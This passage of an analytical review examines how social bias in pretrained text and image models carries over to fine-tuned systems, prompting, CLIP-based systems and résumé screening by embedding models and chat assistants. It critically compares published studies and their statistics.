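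Only the family of datasets made a significant difference. The baseline was Conceptual 12M, whose makers had replaced names in the captions with "person". Models trained on LAION scored 0.33 higher, and those trained on OpenAI's own data 0.35 higher. The highest figure was 0.61, for DFN, where a neural network had picked the pairs most likely to produce an accurate model. The researchers conclude that filtering for quality tends to increase bias, probably because nobody checks how it affects the balance between groups.

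The conclusion about the choice of dataset is firmer than the one about filtering. Apart from DFN, the datasets that differed significantly from the baseline all scored between 0.31 and 0.40 above it, although their makers had filtered them in different ways. The scores also include eight tests, out of 26, that have nothing to do with people. These measure whether a model rates flowers as more pleasant than insects, or musical instruments as more pleasant than weapons. A model that is better at interpreting pictures should score higher on them, and few people would consider that harmful.

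The same problem affects the finding that more biased models often perform better. The researchers correlated each kind of bias with accuracy on 35 tasks and report values from about 0.3 to 0.8. The high values come from the tests without people, at 0.44 to 0.69 for flowers and insects and 0.71 to 0.82 for instruments and weapons. Among the social tests, the only significant positive correlation was 0.35, for race in the pictures-only test. For gender, two correlations were negative, at −0.51 and −0.27. The test counts a more pleasant view of women as the stereotype, so the more accurate models were relatively more favourable to men. These results don't show that a developer must accept more racism or sexism to get a more accurate model.

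Researchers still disagree about whether the amount of training data affects bias. The regression found no effect, but an earlier comparison of nine CLIP models, which the same researchers cite, found less bias with larger datasets. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on more data more closely reproduced the snap judgements people make about character from faces. These findings can all be true, since a model may need many examples to learn a subtle prejudice about faces but far fewer to learn that mechanics are usually men.

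### Auditing the data or the model

An audit of the data can find a problem before anyone pays to train a model, and it can show the developer which examples to change. It can also cover thousands of words at once, whereas someone who tests a model has to guess which stereotypes to look for. But counting words can't show which associations a model will learn, or how the user's labels will affect which ones appear in its output. In LAION-400M, White people appear with crime words less often than expected, yet White faces received the most crime labels in OpenAI's test of CLIP, probably because the label "white" was weak. OpenAI trained CLIP on a different dataset, but a count of that dataset's captions would also be unlikely to predict the result.

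An audit of the model measures what users get, including any effects of training, post-training or added components. It works even when the developer keeps the training data secret, but it can't identify the cause of a bias. To establish the cause with confidence, a researcher would have to train the same model twice, once on the original data and once on altered data, which is expensive for a model of CLIP's size.

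Even public datasets become harder to audit over time. The Munich team's copy of LAION-400M, from September 2022, still had about 91% of the images. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues could retrieve only 46% of the images they sampled from LAION-5B. They also had to use a cleaned version from 2024, because LAION had withdrawn the original after researchers found harmful material in it. Their counts therefore don't describe exactly what older models learned from.

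Many newer models come with no information about their training data, so researchers cannot count what is in it. Longpre and colleagues found that fewer and fewer of the models people download include this information. Someone who downloads a model without it can still test the model for bias but cannot trace the bias to its source.

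## Does a bias score predict what the model does in a task, with or without fine-tuning?

People who test a downloaded model for bias usually want to know how it will behave when they use it. In experiments since 2020, intrinsic bias scores, which are measured on the model as downloaded, predict little about how it behaves after fine-tuning. They predict behavior much better when the user only writes a prompt or searches with the embeddings unchanged. Hugging Face states more simply in its model cards for BERT that the model's bias will affect every fine-tuned version.

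How well a bias score predicts behavior also depends on what it is used to predict. A tester may want to know which jobs a particular model will treat as male, or which of several models is least biased. A score that correctly identifies the stereotyped jobs may still be a poor guide to choosing a model, because a model's job stereotypes can all become milder while their order stays the same.

### Word embeddings inside a trained system

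By 2020 many researchers were trying to lower WEAT scores, assuming this would make systems built on the embeddings fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no study that had confirmed this, so they tested it in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They used word2vec and fastText, two older methods that, like GloVe, give each word one fixed embedding. They trained systems for two tasks on top of these embeddings.

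One task was coreference resolution, in which a system works out whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences came from WinoBias, a dataset that pairs stereotypically male jobs with stereotypically female ones, as in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." A biased system makes more mistakes when "he" becomes "she". The other task was to detect hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where a biased system detects hate speech against some groups better than against others.

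Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues both lowered and raised the bias in embeddings to get many levels of it. One method was to delete up to 5% of the training text. Removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens the stereotype, while removing sentences like "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. The other method was to adjust the finished embeddings, for instance by moving "she" closer to "analyst" and further from "housekeeper". After each change, they recomputed WEAT, retrained the system, and compared its precision and recall between groups. Precision is the share of the system's positive answers that are right, and recall is the true positive rate.

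WEAT did not reliably predict bias in the task. Across the combinations of task, language and embedding, the two clearly rose and fell together only for coreference with word2vec, where the correlation was moderate. With fastText there was no correlation, probably because fastText builds words from fragments, so a change to "child" also affects "childish" and the overall effect is hard to predict. For recall on English hate speech, the correlation was positive when the researchers moved the finished embeddings and negative when they deleted training text. In Spanish, there was no consistent link for either women or migrants.

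### Do both tests measure the same bias?

A low correlation can mean that bias does not carry over to the task, or that the two tests measure different things. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected the second explanation. One of the WEAT lists in the earlier study compares mathematics with the arts, while WinoBias is about jobs such as physician and secretary, and a model could easily have one of these stereotypes without the other.

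They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings of varying bias and took new word lists from the tasks' own data. For coreference, these were the job titles and pronouns in the test sentences. For hate speech, they were the words most typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about each group. They also added a comparison between tweets that a program classed as white-sounding and as African-American-sounding. These are the correlations between WEAT and the gap in the task:

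| Task | Original word lists | Words from the task's data |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

For coreference, matching the words raised the correlation from none to very strong. Some of this improvement comes from the design, because Katô and Miyao changed both the words they scored and the words whose embeddings they altered to create different levels of bias. They used job titles for both in the matched test and words from the original lists for both in the other. Altering the original lists was less likely to change how a coreference system handles job titles such as "physician". The result shows that WEAT can track bias that someone has deliberately increased or decreased, but it is weaker evidence that WEAT would detect differences between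 the embeddings people download.

Even with matching words, an embedding with a neutral WEAT score of zero still led to a biased system, with a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

Matching the words hardly helped with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful, so the system has to use context that a test on single words ignores. Coreference is much closer to what WEAT measures, since the system has to decide which of two jobs goes with "he".

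The choice of text matters for newer models too. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) used versions of RoBERTa fine-tuned to predict people's occupations from the short biographies in BiasInBios. The versions differed in their training data, which in some cases had equal numbers of men and women or no explicitly gendered words. The intrinsic measure was how easily a second program could extract gender from the model's internal representation of a text. This accounted for 57% of the variation in one measure of task bias (*r*² = 0.567) when the texts were the biographies, but 2.5% when they were WinoBias sentences. The study took these measurements after fine-tuning, so even the stronger result does not show that a test of the pretrained model would have predicted task bias.

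Measures of task bias can be just as unstable. Orgad and Belinkov correlated each job's share of women in the training data with the gap in precision between men and women for that job. With the same classifier, the correlation was 0.71 on the original test set and −0.89 on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in every job. No intrinsic score could have predicted both results, so the task measure may explain some of the failures to find bias transfer.

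### Changing the pretrained model

A more direct approach is to change the bias of a pretrained model, fine-tune it, and see whether the finished system changes. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) did this with RoBERTa in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They used the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that bias carries over from the pretrained model to the fine-tuned system.

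Their first task was again to predict people's occupations from BiasInBios, a set of more than 400,000 biographies covering 28 occupations, with the pronouns removed. They measured task bias as the true positive rate for women divided by the rate for men. For the pretrained model, they used Kurita and colleagues' measure of how strongly the model links each job with "she" or "he".

The second task was to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Steed and colleagues measured task bias by how often the system flagged harmless comments as toxic when they mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim". To measure bias in the pretrained model, they had it complete sentences about each group and scored how negative its words were.

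They changed the pretrained model in three ways. They replaced all its weights with random ones, which removes pretraining altogether, or added random noise to its word embeddings. For the biographies, they also used a debiasing method that finds the directions *v* in which embeddings differ by gender and subtracts them from each embedding *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − γ Σⱼ ⟨*h*, *v*ⱼ⟩ *v*ⱼ

Setting γ = 1 removes the gender component. A negative γ adds bias, and a γ above 1 subtracts more than the full gender component. Steed and colleagues tried values from −50 to 50.

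These changes greatly altered the bias of the pretrained model but had little effect on the fine-tuned system. At every value of γ, the system correctly recognised male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female ones. A model with no pretraining had nearly the same gaps across the 28 occupations as the ordinary one, with a correlation of 0.93. For toxic comments the correlation was only 0.64. The median bias there fell somewhat without pretraining, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not fall. Removing pretraining also reduced accuracy from 86% to 80% on biographies and from 94% to 67% on comments.

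### How much did the fine-tuning data explain?

In the ordinary RoBERTa, the intrinsic score did correlate with bias in the task, at 0.43 for the biographies and 0.59 for the comments. Steed and colleagues argue that both correlations reflect a common cause. Online biographies and pretraining text come from the same culture, so nurses are mostly women in both. A fine-tuned system could then learn the stereotype from the biographies alone, and its bias would still match the pretrained model's.

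They tested this with a regression:

log(task bias) = β₀ + β₁ · pretrained bias + β₂ · share of women in the fine-tuning data + controls

The controls allow for differences between test sentences and between versions of the model. If bias came mainly from pretraining, β₁ should be large. Instead, a 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of true positive rates. The debiasing method's reduction in the pretrained model's link between nurses and women was associated with a 0.5% increase in that ratio, a tiny change in the opposite direction from what bias transfer predicts.

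The pretrained model mattered more for toxic comments. An increase of one standard deviation in its negative associations with a term went with a 3.7% increase in false alarms. A 10% increase in the term's toxic mentions in the fine-tuning data went with a 6.3% increase.

The regression may understate the role of pretraining. Women in a dataset can be counted exactly, but the pronoun test is a noisy measure of what RoBERTa has learned, and regressions tend to give less weight to a noisy variable. This problem does not affect the experiment with random weights, which showed that the biographies could produce nearly all of the occupational bias without any pretraining.

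Other results show that pretraining still matters. When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the gaps hardly changed. When they deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned RoBERTa still wrongly flagged much the same terms as toxic (the correlation was 0.93). It classed the single word "gay" as toxic, although the remaining data didn't contain the word. A model without pretraining lost the pattern after the same deletion (the correlation was 0.09). So fine-tuning data can produce a bias on their own, but if they contain nothing about a group, the associations from pretraining persist.

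This partly supports the warning on BERT's model card. Pretrained bias can survive fine-tuning, but a user cannot tell how biased the finished system will be by measuring that bias beforehand. Steed and colleagues tested only one model, in English, on two classification tasks.

### Prompting without training

Prompting does not change a model's weights, so one would expect more of the bias to remain. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias after Prompting* on Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral, mostly in their instruction-tuned versions. They used the same measure before and after prompting to avoid a mismatch, and applied it to the 3,160 sentences of WinoBias. They first recorded which job the model chose when it continued the text. Then they asked it a multiple-choice question about whom the pronoun referred to, with "Unknown" as an option.

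For each job, the bias is the difference between how often the model picks it when the sentence has a male pronoun and when it has a female one. If a model picks "nurse" in 30% of sentences with "he" and 80% of those with "she", the bias is −50 percentage points. Sivakumar and colleagues then calculated Pearson's correlation over 40 jobs, where *x* is a job's bias before prompting and *y* its bias afterwards:

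*r* = Σ(*x* − mean of *x*)(*y* − mean of *y*) / √(Σ(*x* − mean of *x*)² · Σ(*y* − mean of *y*)²)

The correlation was at least 0.94 in every model, with and without examples in the prompt. It was at least 0.97 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Bias can shrink without lowering these correlations. If four jobs have biases of −60, −20, 20 and 60 before prompting and −6, −2, 2 and 6 afterwards, the correlation is 1 although nine tenths of the bias has gone. Something similar happened in Llama 3 70B, whose average bias, ignoring direction, fell from 22.0% to 11.2% when the prompt contained three examples. Falcon 40B's barely changed, from 29.5% to 27.1%, while Llama 3 8B's fell from 36.9% to 25.7%, so Llama 3 8B was more biased than Falcon before prompting and slightly less biased afterwards. The intrinsic score was excellent at predicting which jobs each model would stereotype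 but less reliable at ranking the models by overall bias.

With no examples in the prompt, Llama 3 70B had an average bias of 17.1% on ambiguous sentences and 2.7% on sentences where grammar and meaning settled the answer. Stereotypes seem to affect the model's answers mainly when the sentence leaves the answer open.

Sivakumar and colleagues also tested other groups with a set of questions about people. The lowest correlation across the models was:

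| Kind of bias | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.98 |
| Physical appearance | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 |
| Nationality | 0.42 |

Gender and age therefore give too favourable an impression of how well intrinsic scores predict bias in general.

The main objection to this study is that its two tests use the same sentences, jobs and pronouns, and differ only in the form of the question. This is a fair test of whether prompting changes a bias, but it does not show that WEAT or CrowS-Pairs would predict how a model writes a reference letter. Lum and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they would, since they found a mismatch between short tests and longer, realistic texts, also without fine-tuning.

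### Does general post-training break the link?

Most of these results come from instruction-tuned models, so Sivakumar and colleagues also tested the base versions of Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B. Prompting preserved their biases as well, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. The correlation between each base model and its instruction-tuned version was 0.98 or 0.99, while the average bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon. This fits Yahia and colleagues' finding that post-training leaves stored associations largely intact.

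There is similar evidence for biases of reasoning, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two pretrained models separately on their own and each other's instruction data, then compared the resulting models on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Few of the 32 biases concern social groups, so this is only indirect evidence about stereotypes.

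Steed and colleagues found instead that further training mattered more than pretraining, perhaps because they used a different kind of training data. They trained RoBERTa on hundreds of thousands of examples of one narrow task, and those examples contained the stereotype they measured. Instruction data cover many tasks and may contain little about whether carpenters are men or women, so they are less likely to change what a model has learned about carpenters.

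### Prompts meant to reduce bias

Prompting can preserve bias even when the prompt asks for equality. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same research, found that adding a request for an answer "that promotes gender equality" lowered Llama 3 8B's average bias only from 27.8% to 25.8%. A prompt that told the model to embrace misogyny raised it to 32.8%, and the model refused to answer in nearly 4% of cases. In all four models, the correlation with the original bias stayed at 0.92 or higher whether the prompt encouraged or discouraged bias.

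Sivakumar and colleagues compared more elaborate methods. These are some of their results for Llama 3 8B with no examples in the prompt, with accuracy measured on the sentences that have a right answer:

| Change to the prompt | Average bias | Correlation with original bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 0.98 | 94.9% |
| Request for gender equality | 25.8% | 0.96 | 94.2% |
| Explain possible stereotypes before answering | 29.0% | 0.97 | 94.0% |
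| Answer, then reconsider | 29.6% | 0.97 | 93.6% |
| Answer with neutral placeholders before seeing the real terms | 5.7% | 0.69 | 90.3% |
| State that all flutists are men and all drummers are women | 18.1% | −0.62 | 87.9% |
| The same with "most" instead of "all" | 9.3% | −0.47 | 96.0% |

Asking the model to examine its own answer slightly increased the bias. The placeholders worked best but lowered accuracy somewhat. They presumably help because the model has to work out what the sentence means before it knows which jobs are involved.

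The statement about flutists and drummers is odd because it uses one stereotype to counter another. The correlations were negative when it was added, meaning that the model tended to favour women for "male" jobs and men for "female" ones, so the bias had partly reversed. To check whether just any added sentence would have the same effect, the researchers tried harmless ones such as "all people are alive", and the average bias stayed at 28.9%.

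No method worked in every model. With the placeholders, the correlation was still 0.88 in Llama 3 70B, 0.93 in Falcon and 0.95 in Mistral. The statement that all flutists are men reversed the pattern in both Llama models and Mistral but left Falcon's correlation at 0.87. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models need good reasoning ability to benefit from such prompts. Their evidence is weak, because Llama 3 70B did much better than the 8B version on a reasoning test but responded less to the placeholders.

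Examples can help more than instructions. When the prompt for Llama 3 8B contained 100 examples that went against stereotypes, mostly about the jobs with the worst bias, the average bias fell to 15.1%. On sentences with a right answer, the bias often reversed. But the correlation over all sentences was still 0.91, so most of the original pattern remained. A prompt that works on one model may do nothing on another, so anyone relying on such a prompt has to test it with their own model and task.

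### CLIP on its own and inside a larger system

Two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about image models. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* tested two versions of CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, without further training. In one experiment, the researchers used 1,000 face pictures from each of six groups, such as Black women and Asian men. They calculated whether each picture's embedding lay closer to the 25 most pleasant or the 25 most unpleasant words in a list of about 20,000. Then they had the model retrieve the 500 texts that best matched each picture, and averaged people's pleasantness ratings for the words in those texts.

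Pictures with more unpleasant associations retrieved more unpleasant words. The average correlation was 0.83 over 114 analyses, which covered searches from text to pictures and from pictures to text. Forty-two of the analyses were baseline checks that pleasantness or group membership carried over at all, but the averages for the four experiments on bias were similarly high, from 0.78 to 0.91. Individual results varied more, and one correlation for Asian men was only 0.51 in searches from text to pictures with BLIP-2.

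A high correlation is hardly surprising, because both measures use similarity in the same set of embeddings. A picture that is close to the 25 most unpleasant words will probably also be close to other unpleasant words. The researchers argue that the result is not trivial, because the strength of the correlation differs between groups. In any case, the overlap matters to anyone who searches with CLIP as downloaded, because the search results are a ranking by similarity and no later step can correct a bias in it.

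In the other study, *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) built CLIP into systems that answer questions about pictures and write captions. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, connected each one to the same language model, and trained only the connection, using the same data for all ten. Then they compared bias in each original CLIP model with bias in the finished system, using several measures for gender, skin tone and ethnicity.

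None of the study's 28 correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (*p* = 0.06). With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. But most of the correlations were also weak, and a model that did better on lighter-skinned people before training did not reliably do so afterwards.

Ramos and colleagues' explanation is that the language model stays fixed, so each connection has to translate its CLIP model's embeddings into a form that the same language model can use. This makes the embeddings from the ten CLIP models more alike, with the average similarity between embedding spaces rising from 0.940 to 0.994 on a scale where 1 means identical. The explanation fits their results, but they have not proved it as they claim, because two spaces can be very similar overall and still differ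 in the small part that concerns gender.

Both studies can be right because they describe different uses of CLIP and make different comparisons. In a direct search, CLIP's similarities are the result. In the larger system, a trained connection determines which parts of the embeddings affect the answer, and the language model then writes it. The tests of SteerViT showed that such a connection can also add its own biases. The first study compares pictures within one model and finds that those with unpleasant associations retrieve unpleasant words. The second compares models and finds that a less biased CLIP does not reliably make a less biased system.

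Ramos and colleagues also found that CLIP's own bias score depends on the pictures used to measure it. Across 29 CLIP models, the correlation between gender bias on a whole dataset and gender bias on part of it was 0.59 for watermarked pictures but about zero for sports (−0.01) and guitars (−0.12). The fourth least biased model overall was the most biased on pictures with guitars. If a score on one kind of picture does not predict the score on another, it is unlikely to predict what a captioning system will do.

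### What fine-tuned results say about a model used as downloaded

The studies of fine-tuning show that a large set of task examples can override a pretrained model's bias or produce the same bias independently. That explains the weak link between bias before and after fine-tuning, but it doesn't apply to someone who uses the model as downloaded and supplies no such examples. The studies therefore don't show that bias in a pretrained model is harmless. Steed and colleagues came closest to testing this situation when they deleted identity terms from the fine-tuning data. Once the data no longer mentioned a group, the system relied on what RoBERTa had learned in pretraining. Most users with a small dataset can't count on overriding a bias either. Ramos and colleagues cite a study of image models in which pretrained bias affected the fine-tuned system only when the fine-tuning data were scarce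 or themselves biased.

One problem from the same studies also applies without fine-tuning. A bias score can fail to predict what a model does in a task because the score uses different words, pictures or standards from the task. A low WEAT score for career words is therefore weak evidence that a help centre's search will treat customers equally, even if the model hasn't been fine-tuned. The strong correlations for prompting and for CLIP searches come from tests that closely resemble the use they predict. Once a user has written a test that close to the task, running the task itself and comparing the results by group takes little more work.

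## What happens when unadapted models screen job applicants?

An employer with 500 applications for one job can sort them with a general model without training it further. The employer can turn the job advertisement and the résumés into embeddings and read only the résumés closest to the advertisement, or show an assistant each application and ask whether to invite the person. Researchers have tested both methods on résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. In the main results, embedding models mostly favoured names associated with White people, while most of the recent assistants slightly favoured names associated with Black people and the rest showed no clear difference.

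### Ranking résumés by similarity

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models built on Mistral-7B, an open language model. Their developers had trained them for general search and similar tasks, not for hiring, so an employer could use them as downloaded. The study used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including chief executives, engineers and schoolteachers.

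1. The researchers put a name at the top of each résumé. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White American. The main test used 80 first names, 20 for each combination of race and gender.
2. For each job description, they computed the cosine similarity to every version of every résumé from the same occupation.
3. They selected the 10% of versions that were most similar to the description.
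4. A chi-square test checked whether one group made up more of the selection than chance would allow.

For teachers, pairing each of 20 résumés with 80 names makes 1,600 versions, of which 160 pass the screening for each job. If names make no difference, half of those 160 should have White-associated names.

The ranking does find relevant applicants. Without names, résumés from the right occupation were on average 0.0437 more similar to a job description than résumés from other occupations. Nine occupations and three models gave 27 tests for each comparison:

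| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| Black men and Black women | 14.8% | 66.7% | 18.5% |

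Black men did worst, losing to White men in every test and to Black women in two thirds of them. The preference for men over women was much weaker than the preference for White over Black names. This is easy to miss in the study's abstract, which gives the 85.1% for White names and the 11.1% for women's names but omits the 51.9% for men's.

The percentages in the first row of the table don't correspond to whole numbers of tests (8.6% of 27 is 2.3), so they probably combine several cut-offs. Men's names did better overall, yet women's names were favored in more tests than men's among both White and Black applicants. This may be partly because each comparison has its own top 10%, but the overall gender result looks less reliable than the one for Black men.

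The pattern doesn't follow job stereotypes. The models favored women's names only for engineers, sales workers, and marketing and sales managers, and about 85% of American engineers are men. Measuring which jobs these models link with women would probably not have predicted this. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat White and male as the default for applicants in general.

### Why the choice of names can reverse the race result

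White Americans outnumber Black Americans by about 5.5 to one, so Wilson and Caliskan chose White names for the main test that were about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as the Black men's names. They then repeated the test with 40 other White names that were as common as the Black ones. For example, Joe, in the first set, is about 5.6 times as common as Abdul, while Spencer, in the second, is exactly as common.

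With the second set the result reversed. Black names won 51.9% of the tests and White names 22.2%.

This can happen if a model responds to how common a name is as well as to the race it suggests. Suppose that a name's effect on similarity has two parts:

advantage of White names = *a* · ln(frequency of White names / frequency of Black names) − *b*

Here *a* is the model's preference for common names and *b* is its preference for Black names over equally common White names. With invented values of *a* = 0.002 and *b* = 0.001, White names that are 5.5 times as common as Black names have an advantage of 0.002 × 1.70 − 0.001 = 0.0024. The same model favors Black names by 0.001 when the frequencies are equal, because the logarithm is then zero.

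A plausible reason for such a preference is that common names appear in every kind of document in a model's training data, so they carry little information about a document's content. A rare name may move the résumé's embedding further from the job description's.

The right set of names depends on what the tester wants to know. An employer checking whom the software will reject needs names like those of real applicants, because it doesn't matter to a rejected applicant whether the cause was race or the rarity of the name. A researcher testing whether the model responds to race itself has to compare names of equal frequency.

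Neither set is ideal. The equally common White names include Wilbert, Bennie and Aileen, which may suggest an older applicant. The frequencies are also rough, because the researchers counted names in Dolma, a public collection of text, instead of Mistral-7B's training data, which are secret. They counted "May" more often than "John", presumably because the count includes the month.

Résumé length also affects bias. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each résumé down to a name and a job title, the share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85.2%, and all of the increase came from tests that favored women's names. A name has more influence on the embedding of a short text, so applicants with short résumés may be more exposed to this bias.

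### Asking an assistant for a yes or no

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited 14 assistants from eight developers. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their first and last names. They prompted each assistant to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. The assistant judged each applicant separately, with random word choice switched off.

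GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in most pairs. In 953 pairs it said yes only to the applicant with the White-associated name, and in 443 only to the one with the Black-associated name. The other pairs cancel out, so the gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether the 1,396 pairs with different answers split more unevenly than chance would explain. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the test statistic is

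χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 = 185.6

The 1 is a small correction for using whole numbers. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so it is very unlikely to explain the observed 185.6. The four pairs that share each advertisement are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole advertisements and got a range of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the gap.

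These are the results for all 14 assistants. A positive gap favours White names and a negative one favours Black names. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, is the share of pairs in which the two applicants got different answers.

| Assistant | Says yes to | Gap in points | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 7.4% |
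| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 | 3.7% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | 8.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 5.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% |
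| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% |

Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. The results for the other two, Gemini and Grok, were borderline because they were no longer significant after correcting for 14 tests.

GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points. Gao and colleagues tested 12 of the later models, and ten favoured women. Most of these gaps were below one point, but Claude 3 Haiku's was 5.80 points.

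Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in post-training, which can make a model less likely to show open prejudice against a group. This is plausible, but they tested no base models, and GPT-3.5, their only model from 2023, could have been unusual for its time.

They also report that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, and take this as a sign of a common cause. But their figures hardly support the pattern. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation between the racial and gender gaps is about 0.31, and without GPT-3.5 it is about −0.07.

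The average score for a racial group can also hide differences between men and women. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites a 2025 audit by An and colleagues that used more than 360,000 randomised résumés. Leading assistants such as GPT-4o gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. An employer looking only at the average for Black applicants could conclude that such an assistant was fair.

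### How large are the gaps?

Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points is larger than the 1.6 points that a field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. The comparison is misleading because GPT-3.5 approved 91% of applicants, far more than human recruiters do. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment, a gap of only about 3.2 points gave White applicants a 50% advantage, whereas GPT-3.5's gap was between approval rates of about 92% and 90%. But GPT-3.5 rejected applicants with Black names about a quarter more often than those with White names.

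US regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. As Kitahara and Yamaguchi explain, if a protected group's selection rate is below 80% of the majority group's, that counts as initial evidence of discrimination, and the employer then has to show that the criterion is related to the job. GPT-3.5 passes on race because its rate for Black names is 98% of its rate for White names, although the gap is highly statistically significant. Claude 3 Haiku shows no clear racial bias but would fail on gender, since it said yes to about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79.

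A gap near zero also doesn't mean that names have no effect. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had a gap of 0.16 points, but it gave different answers in 11.7% of pairs and accepted just 13% of applicants. In over 40% of the cases where it accepted the applicant with the White name, it rejected the identical applicant with the Black name. The reverse happened about as often. Even if some of these differences had nothing to do with the name, the decision was close to arbitrary for many applicants.

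### Why the two results are hard to compare

Wilson and Caliskan's 85.1% is a share of tests, while Gao and colleagues' 2.12 points is the size of a gap. A share of significant tests measures how consistently one group came out ahead, but it can be high even when every gap is tiny. For example, if a test combined the results for all 52 teaching jobs, it would cover 8,320 selected versions, enough to make a split of 51.1% to 48.9% significant. The chi-square test also assumes that the selections are independent, but the same 20 résumés appear repeatedly, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

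By the same measure, one of the assistants' 14 tests on race favoured White names (7%), nine favoured Black names (64%) and four favoured neither. The median gap among those nine models is 0.7 points, so saying that "assistants favour Black applicants in 64% of tests" would make the discrimination sound stronger than it is.

The tasks also differ. An embedding search ranks applicants against each other and cuts the list at a fixed point, so a small advantage near the cut-off decides who gets through. The assistants judged one applicant at a time and could approve everyone. Asking an assistant to choose between two applicants might produce larger gaps, as it did in Bai and colleagues' tests with invented people.

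The choice of names may explain part of the contradiction. Gao and colleagues took their names from lists that economists had used in field experiments, and didn't match them by frequency. With equally common names, Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models also tended to favour Black applicants. The studies therefore show that one task can give opposite results, but not that the kind of model is the reason. Establishing that would require running both kinds of model on the same names, résumés and jobs.

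### The wording of the advertisement

Gao and colleagues gave the assistants only the employer, job title, location and date of each advertisement. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, tested whether the rest of the text matters, using six small open models that included versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The prompt explicitly stated the person's race or gender and included no résumé. The model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend the job to that person. This is more like a job site suggesting vacancies to its users than an employer screening applicants.

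For gender, the researchers compared advertisements that used words such as "competitive" and "decisive" with others that used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women's scores averaged 6.72 for the competitive advertisements and 7.53 for the supportive ones, while men's averaged 6.85 and 7.11. The models recommended the supportive jobs more strongly to women than to men, by 0.42 points. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the results as a penalty for women in competitive jobs, but women scored only 0.13 points below men for those jobs.

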